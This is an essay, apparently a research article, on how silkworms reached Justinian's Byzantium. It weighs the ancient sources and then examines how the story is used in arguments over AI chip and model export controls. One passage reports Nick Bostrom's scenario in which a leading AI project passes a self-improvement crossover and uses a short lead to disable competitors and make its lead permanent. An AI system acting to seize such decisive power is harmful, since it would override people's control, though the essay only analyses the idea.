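# Justinian's silkworms as a precedent for the loss of technology monopolies

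## What do the ancient sources say happened?

In the popular version, monks paid by the emperor Justinian hid silkworm eggs in hollow canes and smuggled them out of China, where exporting silkworms carried the death penalty. Their theft ended a Chinese monopoly on silk that had lasted for thousands of years.

Justinian ruled the eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire from Constantinople between 527 and 565. Two sixth-century historians describe how silkworms reached the empire, but much of the popular version appears in neither account. Procopius, who had gone on campaign with Justinian's general Belisarius, wrote within a few years of the event and gives it one paragraph in *History of the Wars*. Theophanes of Byzantium wrote a generation later. His book is lost, but a few lines survive in a ninth-century reader's summary.

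### How silk is made

Silk thread comes from the cocoon of a domesticated moth, *Bombyx mori*. Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, notes that the moth's eggs, laid in spring or autumn, can lie dormant until the next spring, and that a keeper can delay hatching for up to two years by controlling the temperature. A caterpillar (the "worm") hatches from each egg and eats mulberry leaves for several weeks. It then spins a cocoon from one continuous filament, turns into a chrysalis inside, and emerges as a moth.

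Chinese growers of the sixth century usually killed the chrysalis inside the cocoon with boiling water, salt or sunlight. This kept the filament whole, so workers could unwind it as one long thread, called reeled silk. If the grower instead lets the moth come out, it breaks the filament, leaving floss that workers have to spin like wool. Spun silk is rougher and takes more labour.

Sericulture is the raising of silkworms on mulberry leaves and the harvesting of their cocoons. Weavers do not need to know how to do this if they can buy raw silk, the thread or fibre before weaving. This was the Romans' position. *Justinian and the International Silk Trade* (Feltham, 2009) explains that Syria and Egypt already had established textile industries that wove silk, but much or all of the raw silk on the market came from China.

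### Why Justinian wanted his own supply

Silk marked rank, and the law reserved the best of it, especially cloth dyed with murex purple (a dye from sea snails), for the imperial family. But the fourth-century historian Ammianus Marcellinus observed that silk, once confined to the nobility, had spread to every class, even the lowest. Henry Yule translated the passage in 1866 in *Cathay and the Way Thither*, a collection now online through the Digital Silk Road Project.

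Most of this silk came through Persia, Rome's eastern neighbour and most dangerous enemy. Persia lay across the main land routes, and its merchants were also strong at sea. A law in Justinian's Code, which Feltham quotes, limited trade between the two empires to three towns, Nisibis, Callinicum and Artaxata, for the stated purpose of keeping either kingdom's secrets from leaking. On the Roman side, only a small group of officials could buy silk from foreign traders. Persia therefore held a chokepoint, a stage of supply that one party controls and everyone else needs, and the Romans had to accept sudden changes in price and availability.

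Justinian tried to bypass the Persian silk trade. About 531 he sent an ambassador, Julianus, to the Christian king of Aksum, in Ethiopia. Procopius reports the proposal in the first book of the *Wars*, in a passage reprinted in *Ancient Accounts of Arabia*. The Ethiopians would buy silk from India and resell it to the Romans. They would make a great deal of money, and the Romans' only gain would be that they no longer had to pay their enemy. The king agreed, but the plan failed because Persian merchants were always waiting at the harbours where the Indian ships first put in, and they bought up whole cargoes.

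Justinian also tried to hold down the price of silk at home, according to Procopius's *Secret History*, a furious attack on him and the empress Theodora. Merchants had raised the price of silk garments, blaming the Persians and the import duties. Justinian capped it at eight gold coins a pound, with confiscation as the penalty for charging more. The importers were paying more than that, so they quietly sold off their stock and left the trade. Theodora heard of the sales, seized the goods and fined the sellers. The treasurer, Peter Barsymes, then took over the whole business and sold dyed silk at six gold coins an ounce, or seventy-two for a Roman pound of twelve ounces, which was nine times the legal maximum. Artisans in the old silk cities of Beirut and Tyre went hungry, and many emigrated to Persia.

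Procopius hated the people he was describing, so his figures are somewhat suspect. The order of events is more certain, because Theodora died in 548 and the quarrel over prices must therefore have come before the monks arrived. By the time they came, the treasury was the empire's silk merchant and had an obvious use for a domestic supply.

### Procopius's paragraph

Procopius tells the story in the eighth book of the *Wars*, during his account of a conflict with Persia over Lazica, in modern Georgia. Justinian had just bought a five-year truce for 2,600 pounds of gold, and many of his subjects complained that they were now paying tribute. About this time, Procopius writes, certain monks arrived from India. They had learned that the emperor wanted the Romans to stop buying silk from the Persians, and they promised that the Romans would no longer need to buy it from Persia or any other people.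 They had spent a long time in a country called Serinda, whose location historians still dispute, and had learned there exactly how to produce silk on Roman soil.

Justinian questioned the monks closely. They told him that certain worms made silk naturally. They said that nobody could bring the worms alive, but that bringing the eggs was quite easy. Each worm laid countless eggs, and people could hatch them long after laying by covering them with dung to keep them warm. The emperor promised the monks large gifts if they could prove it. They went back to Serinda, returned with eggs, hatched them as they had described, and fed the worms on mulberry leaves. Procopius concludes that the Romans produced silk in their own land from then on.

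Procopius does not describe a theft. In his account, nobody in Serinda objects, the monks hide nothing, and the only obstacle is that caterpillars would not survive the journey. The adversary is Persia, and Procopius closes the episode by remarking that this was how things stood between the Romans and the Persians, both in the war and in regard to silk.

Some of the espionage in the story comes from translation. In *The Roman Silk Industry*, a widely copied English text of Procopius, Justinian asks the monks "whether he might have the secret". In the Greek, he asks whether their account is true, and there is no word for a secret. The monks also go back to "India" in the English text, but the manuscripts disagree on this point, with Serinda in one and India in another.

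### Theophanes of Byzantium

Theophanes wrote a ten-book history that began under Justin II, Justinian's nephew and successor. It survives only as a summary in the reading notes of Photius, a ninth-century patriarch of Constantinople. In Wu's translation, a Persian showed people in Constantinople how silkworms come into being, which the Romans had not known. He had carried the eggs in the hollow stem of a plant from the land of the Seres, the Greek name for the distant people who produced silk. At the beginning of spring he put the eggs on mulberry leaves, and the worms fed, "grew wings and did all the work". Justin later showed the process to Turkish visitors, who were astonished because the Turks by then controlled the markets where the Seres traded.

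Some modern pages misattribute this text. A teaching page of the American Historical Association, AHA (2024), credits it to Theophanes the Confessor, whose chronicle dates from the early ninth century. The AHA took the quotation from Feltham, who also places Theophanes some two and a half centuries after the event. The mistake makes a near-contemporary source seem like a late one. Yule dated the passage correctly in 1866, under the heading "End of sixth century".

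| | Procopius | Theophanes |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought the eggs | Several monks who had come from India | One Persian |
| From where | Serinda | The land of the Seres |
| How | No details | In the hollow stem of a plant |
| What the Romans learned | Worms make silk; eggs survive the journey and hatch under warm dung; the worms eat mulberry leaves | Eggs go on mulberry leaves in early spring; the worms feed and grow wings |
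| Justinian's part | Questions the monks, promises a reward, sends them back | None |

A reader can reconcile the two accounts with some effort. Feltham suggests that the monks were Christians from Sogdiana, a trading region in Central Asia that had once been a Persian province, and a Greek writer might well have called such a man a Persian. This is a guess, and it seems safer to rely on what the accounts share, which is that in Justinian's reign somebody brought silkworm eggs from a country beyond Persia, and people in Constantinople hatched them and raised the worms on mulberry leaves.

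The AHA goes further and treats the whole story as a legend with no historical basis. That looks too strong for the core of the story, because Procopius was a well-placed contemporary and Justin had live silkworms to show the Turks, whose first embassy came in 568.

Theophanes's claim that the worms were unknown to the Romans needs qualifying, because Aristotle had described a silk-producing caterpillar some nine centuries earlier, in connection with the Greek island of Kos. It was probably a local wild species, and most people had forgotten it by Justinian's day.

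### The date

Neither writer gives a year. The usual date, 552, is an inference from where Procopius placed his paragraph about the monks. Two chapters earlier, he dates the truce to the twenty-fifth year of Justinian's reign, which is 551 or 552 counting from 527. He then describes a late autumn so warm that roses bloomed again. The monks arrive "at about this time", and immediately afterward Procopius turns to the end of the winter, when the Persian envoy reaches home with the gold. A footnote in Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (CCEL's *Note 076*) credits the date 552 to Pagi, a seventeenth-century French scholar.

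At best, this dates the monks' offer. They still had to travel to Serinda and back. *Silk Worms Are Smuggled to the Byzantine Empire* (Hunt, 2022) puts the journey from China at about 230 days one way. Serinda may have been closer, but the eggs could easily have arrived a year or more after the monks spoke with Justinian.

Theophanes dates the event only to Justinian's reign, so it could have happened in any year of the reign up to 565. Hunt chooses 563 without giving an argument, and mentions that others prefer about 552 or some time before 561. Hunt's date fits badly with Procopius, who finished the *Wars* in the 550s and describes silk production as already under way.

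### The cane, the ban and the death penalty

The hollow cane comes from Theophanes's account of a Persian, but retellings such as Hunt's give it to Procopius's monks. Even in Theophanes's account, the cane may not have been a hiding place. In Yule's version, on the Digital Silk Road Project's site, the Persian carries the eggs "(concealed) in a walking-stick", and the brackets mark "concealed" as the translator's addition. Wu's translation doesn't mention concealment, and Wu suggests that the stem may have helped to keep the eggs at the right temperature.

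Procopius does not say how many monks there were or name their church. In Historia's retelling they are two Nestorians, members of an eastern church established in Persia. At least the number is an old addition, since the Latin caption of a Netherlandish engraving from about 1595 already has "two monks". Procopius also never names China. Hunt assumes Serinda means China, and the closest reference to China in the ancient texts is Theophanes's mention of the Seres.

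The idea of a guarded Chinese secret is common in modern histories. Alexander Vasiliev's *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, available online from Elpenor, describes China as guarding silk production "in deep secrecy". The idea of an export ban most likely comes from a different silkworm story, set in Khotan, an oasis kingdom in the Tarim Basin, now in western China. Xuanzang, a seventh-century Chinese Buddhist monk, recorded it. A king of Khotan married a princess from an "eastern kingdom", and she smuggled silkworm eggs into Khotan, hidden in her headdress in the familiar version. As queen, she issued a decree, inscribed on stone, forbidding anyone to kill silkworms; growers had to wait until the moths had left the cocoons. The rule still held in Xuanzang's time, and anyone who broke it lost the right to farm silk for several years. A painted wooden panel from the region, now in the British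 Museum, shows the princess.

This story at least implies a ban, because the bride had to smuggle the silkworms. But it is a legend about how silkworms came to Khotan, well before Justinian, and the eastern kingdom may have been the small nearby state of Loulan rather than China. Feltham, who dates the marriage to 440, thinks silk-making was probably no longer a secret by then.

The evidence for a death penalty is even weaker. Feltham writes that China executed anyone who passed knowledge of sericulture abroad, but cites no source. Procopius and Theophanes mention no such penalty, and in Wu's retelling of Xuanzang's story, the only punishment is for killing silkworms. Procopius does mention a Roman law that made it a capital crime to sell iron to Indians and Ethiopians, in the same passage as the embassy to Aksum.

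## Did the eggs end a Chinese silk monopoly?

The evidence is against the eggs having ended a Chinese silk monopoly. Other countries had raised silkworms for centuries by the time the eggs arrived in about 552, so China no longer had a monopoly. The eggs probably didn't give Byzantium an industry either, since nobody has found solid evidence of silk-growing in the empire before the eleventh century. And China was still the world's largest producer of silk thread in the middle of the nineteenth century.

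### Silkworms outside China

A country or group has a technology monopoly when it alone can make a product, whether or not others can buy it. China had one in mulberry silk for a long time. Zanier (2020), in *The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration*, dates the domestication of the silkworm there to about 4000 BCE or earlier. He thinks sericulture began to spread from China a few centuries before the Common Era, moving east towards Korea and Japan long before it went west. Feltham says Chinese migrants took it to Korea around 200 BCE.

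Sericulture is first known to have spread west to Khotan, the oasis kingdom of the smuggling princess. In January 1901 the archaeologist Aurel Stein was digging at Niya, a settlement about 150 kilometres east of the modern town, when he realised that the dead tree trunks around him were mulberries. The inhabitants had abandoned Niya in the third century CE, so they had presumably raised silkworms before then. Archaeologists have since found cocoons in the area, and Wu reports that the oldest of four cocoons with a moth's exit hole dates from before the fourth century. He thinks sericulture reached Khotan between the second century BCE, when the Silk Road opened, and the third century CE.

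Khotan is in China today, but China had lost control of the oases after the Han dynasty fell in the early third century, and Khotan had its own king. *Wefts and Worms* (2023), a chapter on silk in the West before 1300, dates the start of the Chinese monopoly's breakdown to around the middle of the third century, about three hundred years before the monks met Justinian.

Other moths also make usable silk, and people outside China used it very early. Excavators at Harappa and Chanhudaro, in the Indus valley, found silk from wild Indian species dating from between 2450 and 1900 BCE. In the first century CE, Pliny described the caterpillar that Aristotle had linked with the Aegean island of Kos. He believed that it ate cypress, terebinth, ash and oak, and he despised men who wore its silk. None of this threatened China much. Zanier thinks that wild silk hardly mattered west of China except in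 parts of India, and the Romans kept paying a great deal for mulberry silk.

Ancient writers sometimes confused wild silk with mulberry silk, which has produced some false early dates. A third-century Chinese work, the *Brief History of Wei*, credits the Roman Empire with mulberry silkworms. Wu rejects this because the same work later describes the Romans as weaving wild silk, and as so eager for Chinese silk that they buy it by sea and unravel it to make their own cloth. The information probably came from Parthian sailors who talked to a Chinese envoy in AD 97.

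India is a less certain example than Khotan because sources disagree about when it acquired domesticated silkworms. Feltham says Buddhist monks brought Chinese silkworms to northern India soon after 300. Wu finds only wild silk there in Justinian's time, and cites a silkworm genome study suggesting that the domesticated species reached Europe before it reached South Asia.

### A slow start in Byzantium

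Procopius writes that after the monks brought the eggs, the Romans produced silk in their own land. Wu finds no solid evidence that they did so before the eleventh century, and he argues that Byzantine weavers still depended on thread from abroad into the tenth century or later. Zanier writes that for the three or four centuries after Justinian, "there is not a single piece of evidence" for the common belief that the eggs freed Byzantium from Persian middlemen. He believes the story of the eggs, but guesses that the attempt to produce silk either failed outright or continued for decades with only a little silk of poor quality.

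This is partly an argument from silence, in a period that left few records. No Byzantine cocoons or pictures of silkworm-raising survive. Surviving cloth doesn't prove local sericulture, because Byzantine weavers may have used imported thread. There are also traces of sericulture in the gap. Wu's footnotes list a passage by George of Pisidia, a court poet of the early seventh century, among Byzantine accounts of sericulture. The passage doesn't show that there was an industry, but people in Constantinople evidently still knew about silkworms. Zanier takes papers from medieval Cairo, which are hard to date, as a sign that Sicily, Tunisia and the Syrian coast were producing some raw silk of medium to low quality before the tenth century.

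Better evidence comes later. A mid-tenth-century calendar from Cordoba, in Muslim Spain, lists silkworm-raising as a regular source of tax revenue. In Calabria, the toe of Italy and then a Byzantine province, an early eleventh-century parchment entitles the bishop of Reggio to a fee from people who picked leaves from the many mulberry trees on his land.

Zanier attributes the delay mainly to the trees. In the wet summers of China, Korea and Japan, growers can raise mulberries as low bushes and pick them soon after planting. Mediterranean summers are dry, so the mulberry has to grow into a full tree with deep roots. Growers must wait six to eight years before they can safely strip its leaves, and the tree needs another twenty to reach full size. Trees planted in 553 would have matured around 580, and by 619 the Persians had taken Damascus, Jerusalem and Egypt.

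Growers also believed that imported silkworms degenerated after a few years, so they kept sending for fresh eggs from the place of origin. Modern scientists doubt that the worms degenerated, but the practice was almost universal until the eighteenth century, and a war could easily interrupt the supply.

Slow-growing trees and a lack of eggs can explain a delay of decades, but not obviously one of four centuries. Wu has a different explanation, which depends on where the eggs came from.

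### Where was Serinda?

Scholars have placed Procopius's Serinda in China, the Tarim Basin, Sogdiana, Ceylon, northern India, Cochinchina (southern Vietnam), the Caspian coast and even Syria, mostly by arguing about names. Wu instead looks for a region whose silk-growing methods match those that reached Constantinople. From the two ancient accounts, he gathers that the worms ate mulberry leaves, the growers warmed the eggs with dung, and the moths came out of their cocoons alive. He infers the last point from Theophanes's remark that the worms "grew wings".

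| Region | Silkworms in the mid-sixth century, according to Wu | What growers did with the chrysalis |
|---|---|---|
| China | Domesticated, fed on mulberry | Usually killed it |
| Khotan and nearby oases | Domesticated, fed on mulberry | Let the moth emerge |
| India | Wild species | Often killed it |
| Sogdiana | No compelling evidence of any | |
| Caspian region | No solid evidence of any | |
| Syria | Wild species at most | Unknown |

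Only Khotan and its neighbours fit. Most of the written evidence that growers there spared the worms comes from Buddhists, who had religious reasons to praise the practice, but the pierced cocoons and some spun-silk cloth from the region support it.

If Wu is right, Byzantium learned an inferior method. Growers who wait for the moth to emerge can produce only spun silk, the rougher and more laborious kind. Wu thinks this explains why sericulture stayed small while imports continued. In support, he cites a study of patterned silks from the Mediterranean and Near East, made between about 600 and 1300, in which spun yarn is rare and reeled yarn is the norm.

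The argument's weak point is its reliance on the phrase "grew wings". Anyone who starts with a batch of eggs has to let some moths emerge to lay the next year's eggs, and a sensible keeper would probably let nearly all of the first generation in a new country emerge. Theophanes was describing a demonstration of how silkworms come into being, and in the few lines that survive he doesn't mention what anyone did with the cocoons. He could have written the same words about a Chinese grower's breeding stock.

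Wu has two later sources, but one has a similar problem. Michael of Ephesus, in the twelfth century, describes moths leaving their cocoons in a commentary on Aristotle's book about animal reproduction, where the life cycle was the subject. Manuel Philes, a poet who died around 1345, is more useful because Wu reads him as saying that people went on to process the empty cocoon, though he was writing eight centuries after the eggs arrived.

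The dung is even weaker evidence for Khotan. Procopius's monks describe it, while the Chinese farming manual that Wu uses mentions only fires to heat the silkworm house. But Wu cites no text or find that shows growers in Khotan using dung. He concludes that they did because he has already identified Khotan as the source, so the dung cannot also count as evidence for Khotan. The patterned silks don't settle much either, because they would contain little spun yarn whether they were made from imported thread or by Byzantine growers who had learned to kill the chrysalis and reel the silk.

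Khotan remains the best candidate because, of the places on the list with good evidence of mulberry silkworms in the sixth century, it was the nearest to Constantinople. Wu's account of why Byzantine silk production grew so slowly is more speculative.

Feltham emphasizes the Sogdians, the merchants of Samarkand and neighbouring cities, who ran much of the caravan trade. She takes Serinda to be Central Asia and thinks that Sogdians were raising silkworms on a small scale by the sixth century. Wu disagrees, citing a mid-seventh-century mural in Samarkand that shows Chinese envoys presenting the king with silk, including strings of cocoons, which would be an odd gift where cocoons were common. He also points to Sogdian envoys who came to Constantinople around 570 and were surprised by the emperor's silkworms, although they may only have been surprised that the Romans had any.

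These views are compatible, since Sogdians could have carried eggs from Khotan. Feltham thinks they would have been willing to, even though they made their living selling silk. Sogdians regularly gave valuable gifts to rulers whose markets they hoped to enter, and one Sogdian, He Chou, rose to head the Chinese emperor's wardrobe by teaching the palace weavers to make Persian-style cloth. They may also have known that a silk industry takes "a great deal more than a hollow staff full of silkworm eggs". This is plausible, but no source identifies the monks as Sogdians. In *The Invisible and the Visible*, Ilyasova (2025) notes that researchers are still debating what part the Sogdians played in the spread of silk.

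Sericulture also spread west independently of Justinian. Zanier traces it from Khotan to Merv, in modern Turkmenistan, where it was flourishing by the late ninth century, then through eastern Iran to the Caspian and the Caucasus. Growers in Gorgan, near the Caspian, sent to Merv for fresh eggs. Some of the silkworms later raised around the Mediterranean may have come by this route, in which case the monks' eggs were not the only ancestors of the industry credited to them.

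### Chinese silk after 552

Sixteen years after the usual date for the monks' arrival, Sogdian merchants still thought of Constantinople as the best place to sell raw silk. The Sogdians had recently become subjects of the Turks, who had more silk than they could use. By Feltham's figures, two rival kingdoms in northern China were each paying the Turks about 100,000 pieces a year not to invade.

The Sogdians first tried to sell their silk in Persia. Menander's late sixth-century *Historia (continuation of Agathias)* describes how they asked the Turkish ruler, Sizabul, to send an embassy there under their leader Maniakh. The Persian king, Khosro, did not want them travelling freely in his territory. After putting them off for days, he bought their silk at a fair price and burned it in front of them. Sizabul sent a second embassy. According to Yule's translation of the account, on the Digital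 Silk Road Project's site, Khosro had all but three or four of these envoys poisoned and spread word that the dry Persian heat had killed them.

Maniakh then suggested the Romans because, according to Menander, they used more silk than other people. He reached Constantinople in 568 with a valuable gift of raw silk. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Sogdian Trade* explains that he was seeking a market for the thousands of rolls of silk that China was paying in tribute. He would have had little reason to go if Byzantium had been producing enough raw silk of its own.

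The embassy led to more diplomacy than trade. McLaughlin and Kim judge that Roman political and military interests overtook the Sogdians' commercial ones. Justin II sent a general, Zemarchus, back with the embassy to seal an alliance against Persia, but relations had soured by 579. In 581 the new Sui dynasty stopped the payments to the Turks, which ended the surplus of silk that the Sogdians had been trying to sell.

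Chinese silk kept going west. Between 640 and 755 the Tang dynasty sent more than a tenth of its tax revenue there, mostly as rolls of silk and hemp, to pay its armies in Central Asia and finance its expansion. The Sogdians handled much of the trade that followed. Their trade collapsed after 755 because a rebellion in China forced the Tang to withdraw its garrisons, not because of competition from Byzantine silk. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, nobody knows the volume of the trade, so we couldn't detect a small loss of sales to Byzantium today, but there is no evidence of a large one.

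Much later, Lucca in Tuscany became famous for its silk cloth. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries it got an average of 70 to 80 per cent of its raw silk from Iran, Central Asia and China, and little or none from Italy. Feltham considers China the main source of the finest silks until well into the eighteenth century. In the decades around 1800, Europeans, especially the French, were still sending experts to China to learn how it made such good silk so cheaply, but they brought back little of use.

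China eventually lost its lead to better machinery and organisation. From the 1670s Piedmont, in northern Italy, used improved reels and water-powered twisting mills to make a thread called organzine. Zanier thinks organzine may have been the only textile product clearly better than its Chinese equivalent before the Industrial Revolution. By the mid-nineteenth century Italy was second only to China in silk thread, and by the early twentieth Japan had overtaken Italy.

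### Byzantium's own secrets

By the tenth century Constantinople had a weaving industry worth protecting, and its emperors imposed the kind of controls that the popular story attributes to China. The law already banned exports of gold, iron, weapons, wine and fish sauce, and *Monopoly and Privileged Free Trade in the Eastern Mediterranean (8th-14th century)* shows that the Byzantines added the best silks to the list. The ban was mainly for prestige, since purple silk expressed the majesty of the state and emperors gave it as a diplomatic gift. *Silks, skills and opportunities in Byzantium* (2016) adds that a monopoly on the finest cloth gave subjects and foreigners a reason to seek the emperor's favour by serving him.

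The detailed rules are in the *Book of the Eparch*, regulations for the guilds of Constantinople from about 911; the eparch was the city's governor. Weavers and merchants had to declare any garment worth more than ten gold coins. Dealers in raw silk could not sell it to Jews, who traded over long distances, or to anyone else who would resell it outside the city. This rule protected the supply of local workshops, and it makes sense only if raw silk was still scarce. A workshop owner who sold a slave, workman or foreman to foreigners lost his hand. The evidence for this Byzantine penalty for passing silk-making skill abroad is much better than the evidence for the Chinese death penalty.

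Merchants evaded the controls anyway. In 968 Liutprand, bishop of Cremona, came to Constantinople as ambassador of the western emperor Otto I and bought some purple silks to take home. According to Greek Reporter's *The Unforgettable Insults* (2025), officials confiscated them on the grounds that only Byzantines were worthy of the colour. Liutprand wrote that merchants from Venice and Amalfi were already selling the forbidden silks in Italy. By the twelfth century the restrictions had mostly disappeared. Thebes, Corinth and Andros produced large amounts of good silk, and the emperors granted Italian merchants trading privileges that did not mention a ban.

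Byzantium lost some of its silk workers in 1147, when the fleet of Roger II, the Norman king of Sicily, raided Greece and carried them off from Thebes. Roger settled them in Palermo and, according to the German chronicler Otto of Freising, had them teach his own subjects to weave. Kelly (2024) argues that forced labour had already been a key factor in the Byzantine emperors' own textile factories since the fourth century.

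Roger's captives were already skilled, and the island they were taken to probably had some raw silk. Justinian's monks brought the eggs and knew how to hatch and feed the worms, but they came to a country with few mulberry groves and, as far as anyone knows, nobody who had ever reeled a cocoon. Because the two cases involve different stages of production, comparing them can't clearly show whether moving people mattered more than moving eggs. Both do fit Zanier's general view that instructions alone could not spread sericulture, and that either experienced growers had to move or outsiders had to work beside them for years.

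Zanier's best example is from England, where the Lombe brothers obtained, and perhaps stole, the plans of Piedmont's twisting machines around 1720 and built giant copies at Derby. He calls the result a miserable failure, because the mill had neither workers who knew the process nor the carefully reeled thread that the machines needed. Later imitators hired workers as well as copying the machines. From 1769 scores of silk reelers, most of them from Piedmont, went to Bengal, and others went to northern Portugal after 1778. These ventures were only partly successful, and Zanier attributes this to local economies that lacked much of what Piedmont had.

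## What has the story been used to argue about AI and export controls?

Some writers on AI policy cite the silk story to argue that export controls (legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad) cannot last, while others cite it to argue that they can hold for centuries. Both sides mostly rely on the popular version, in which China guarded a secret until somebody stole it.

### Opposite lessons

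In September 2023 a teardown of Huawei's newest phone for Bloomberg News revealed a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Shanghai chipmaker. The processor was two generations behind the best Western chips, but more advanced than US sanctions were meant to allow. *Chips, silk and paper*, a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted in BusinessWorld, compares it with silk, paper and porcelain, all Chinese technologies that foreigners eventually acquired. The columnist concludes that "commerce will almost always force out technological secrets".

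The columnist treats the story of Justinian's monks as a legend and suggests that traders had probably taken knowledge of silkworms west much earlier, "just because such things do slip through". This argument is circular, because the columnist's only evidence for the leak is the rule that secrets leak, and the columnist then uses the leak as an example of that rule. The guess is partly right, since Khotan had silkworms centuries before Justinian. But the columnist uses it to explain an "explosion" of Byzantine silk manufacturing under Justinian, and neither Wu nor Zanier finds evidence of one.

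The theft version is also still used. Geekweek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki*, a Polish article, covers technology espionage from the sixth century to Nvidia's AI chips.

A reader of Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, drew the opposite lesson. Ball had written about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), it was the first US rule to put export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Those controls covered only the most advanced closed models. The rule also capped the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

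Ball had compared the rule to Britain's attempts to keep its textile technology secret. The reader countered that Chinese dynasties had kept silk-making from the rest of the world for a thousand years. The reader thought that controls work if they are strong enough to protect the monopoly and a government can enforce them, and that the United States had a good chance of keeping its lead for at least a decade.

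This argument overstates the role of secrecy by crediting it with the whole length of the monopoly. Sericulture was hard to move even with everyone's cooperation, so it might have stayed in China for many centuries without any controls. The length of the monopoly is also uncertain, and China may have lost it before Rome existed. *Silkworm cultivation predated the Silk Road in southern Central Asia* (Ogliore 2026) reports research suggesting that people brought silkworms to the region about 4,000 years ago, nearly 2,000 years earlier than scholars had assumed.

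In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses silk to discuss how far ahead of its rivals one AI project could get. He argues that technology has spread faster and faster over the long run of history, and silk is his first example of how slowly it used to spread. He puts China's monopoly at over two thousand years. The Chinese were also making porcelain by about 600, but Europeans did not master it until the eighteenth century. Among the six Cold War military and space technologies he examines, the second superpower's lag behind the first was about one month for launching a person into space, 49 months for the atomic bomb, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

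Bostrom repeats the claim that exporting silkworms was punishable by death, and he dates Byzantine silk production to 522, five years before Justinian became emperor. He warns in an endnote that the story of the monks may not hold up under scrutiny. These mistakes have little effect on his argument, which depends only on silk-making having spread slowly. Even if silkworms reached Central Asia 4,000 years ago, that was still about a thousand years after his rough date for the start of Chinese production.

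Bostrom's choice of followers matters more, because the Cold War gaps are between two superpowers racing each other, each with its own scientists. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but by his own table Pakistan took until 1998 and North Korea until 2006, and most countries still don't have one. A technology can therefore reach a determined rival quickly and everyone else very slowly, or not at all.

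### Do secrets always leak?

Anyone who wants to use the columnist's claim against chip controls needs three premises:

1. Every technological secret gets out sooner or later.
2. Export controls work by keeping secrets.
3. A control that will eventually fail is not worth having.

The columnist doesn't defend the third claim and concedes that the United States could slow the spread of chip technology by tightening its sanctions. But without that claim, the other two give no reason to drop the controls.

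The usual support for the first premise is a list of famous leaks, which is a biased sample. Monks smuggling silkworm eggs in hollow canes make a good story, but there is much less to tell about a secret that holds, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. Bostrom mentions a case that came to light only later. By the early 1970s, cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Britain's monopoly ended without a leak when academics arrived at the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

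Figures on espionage can mislead in a similar way. In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence operations. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) quotes him as evidence of how much got out. But his figure is a share of what the Soviets obtained, and we would also need to know what they tried to get and couldn't.

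The second premise is often false, because many export controls restrict goods. A rival who can't buy them may find a substitute without learning anyone's secret. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it imported more of the older machines and used them to make seven-nanometre chips. Porcelain, which is on the columnist's own list, fits the same pattern. According to the column, factories at Meissen and Limoges found the right clay and worked out how to fire it.

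This is a problem for supporters of controls, because a monopoly can end even if no secret leaks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Nobody needed to steal GPS, and even close allies wanted an alternative. Justinian had a similar motive for wanting silkworms, because he depended on Persia for silk.

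The third premise is the weakest, because a temporary lead can be valuable. By the columnist's own account, China's monopoly on paper lasted six centuries. A government that delayed a rival for a twentieth of that time, or 30 years, would probably consider the policy a success. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says US chip controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI and give the United States more time to advance its own. It predicts that the controls alone will largely fail even at this, and not only because of smuggling. That objection is serious, but judging it requires evidence about chips and the Chinese economy, not just the fact that secrets eventually get out.

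The value of a delay depends on what the leader can do with the time. Bostrom imagines an AI project that needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. After nine months it reaches a crossover point, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and progress is much faster in the last three months. If a rival starts six months later, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this could be enough for the leader to disable its competitors and make its lead permanent. On these assumptions, a control that delayed a rival by six months could matter more than one that protected silk for a thousand years. If AI progress is slower, or a lead gives its owner less power over others, a six-month delay would matter far less.

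### Textile machines, encryption and CoCom

Silk is a poor case for judging whether export controls work, because nobody can show that China had one on silkworms, let alone how well officials enforced it. Three later cases involve real laws and much better records.

Britain tried to stop exports of its textile machinery some decades after the Lombe brothers had copied Piedmont's. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short piece based on David Jeremy's research on the period from 1780 to 1843, describes customs and security agencies far too weak to deter or catch smugglers. Britain eventually abandoned most of the restrictions as unenforceable. This precedent is better documented than the silkworm story and seems to be stronger evidence against controls. However, the same piece stresses that the US government is much more capable today than the British government was then,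 so the failure may reflect weak Georgian customs enforcement more than a problem with export controls in general.

US controls on encryption failed for a different reason. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to deny adversaries secure communications. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry lobbied for change, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions. Better border checks would not have helped much, because software is so easy to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight AI models, which anyone can download.

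The comparison is weaker for models that a company keeps on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The control was clumsy and alarmed US allies, but it did cut customers off, because they had been using the models over the internet and had no copy of the weights.

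The Cold War case is the largest of the three. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most members of NATO coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

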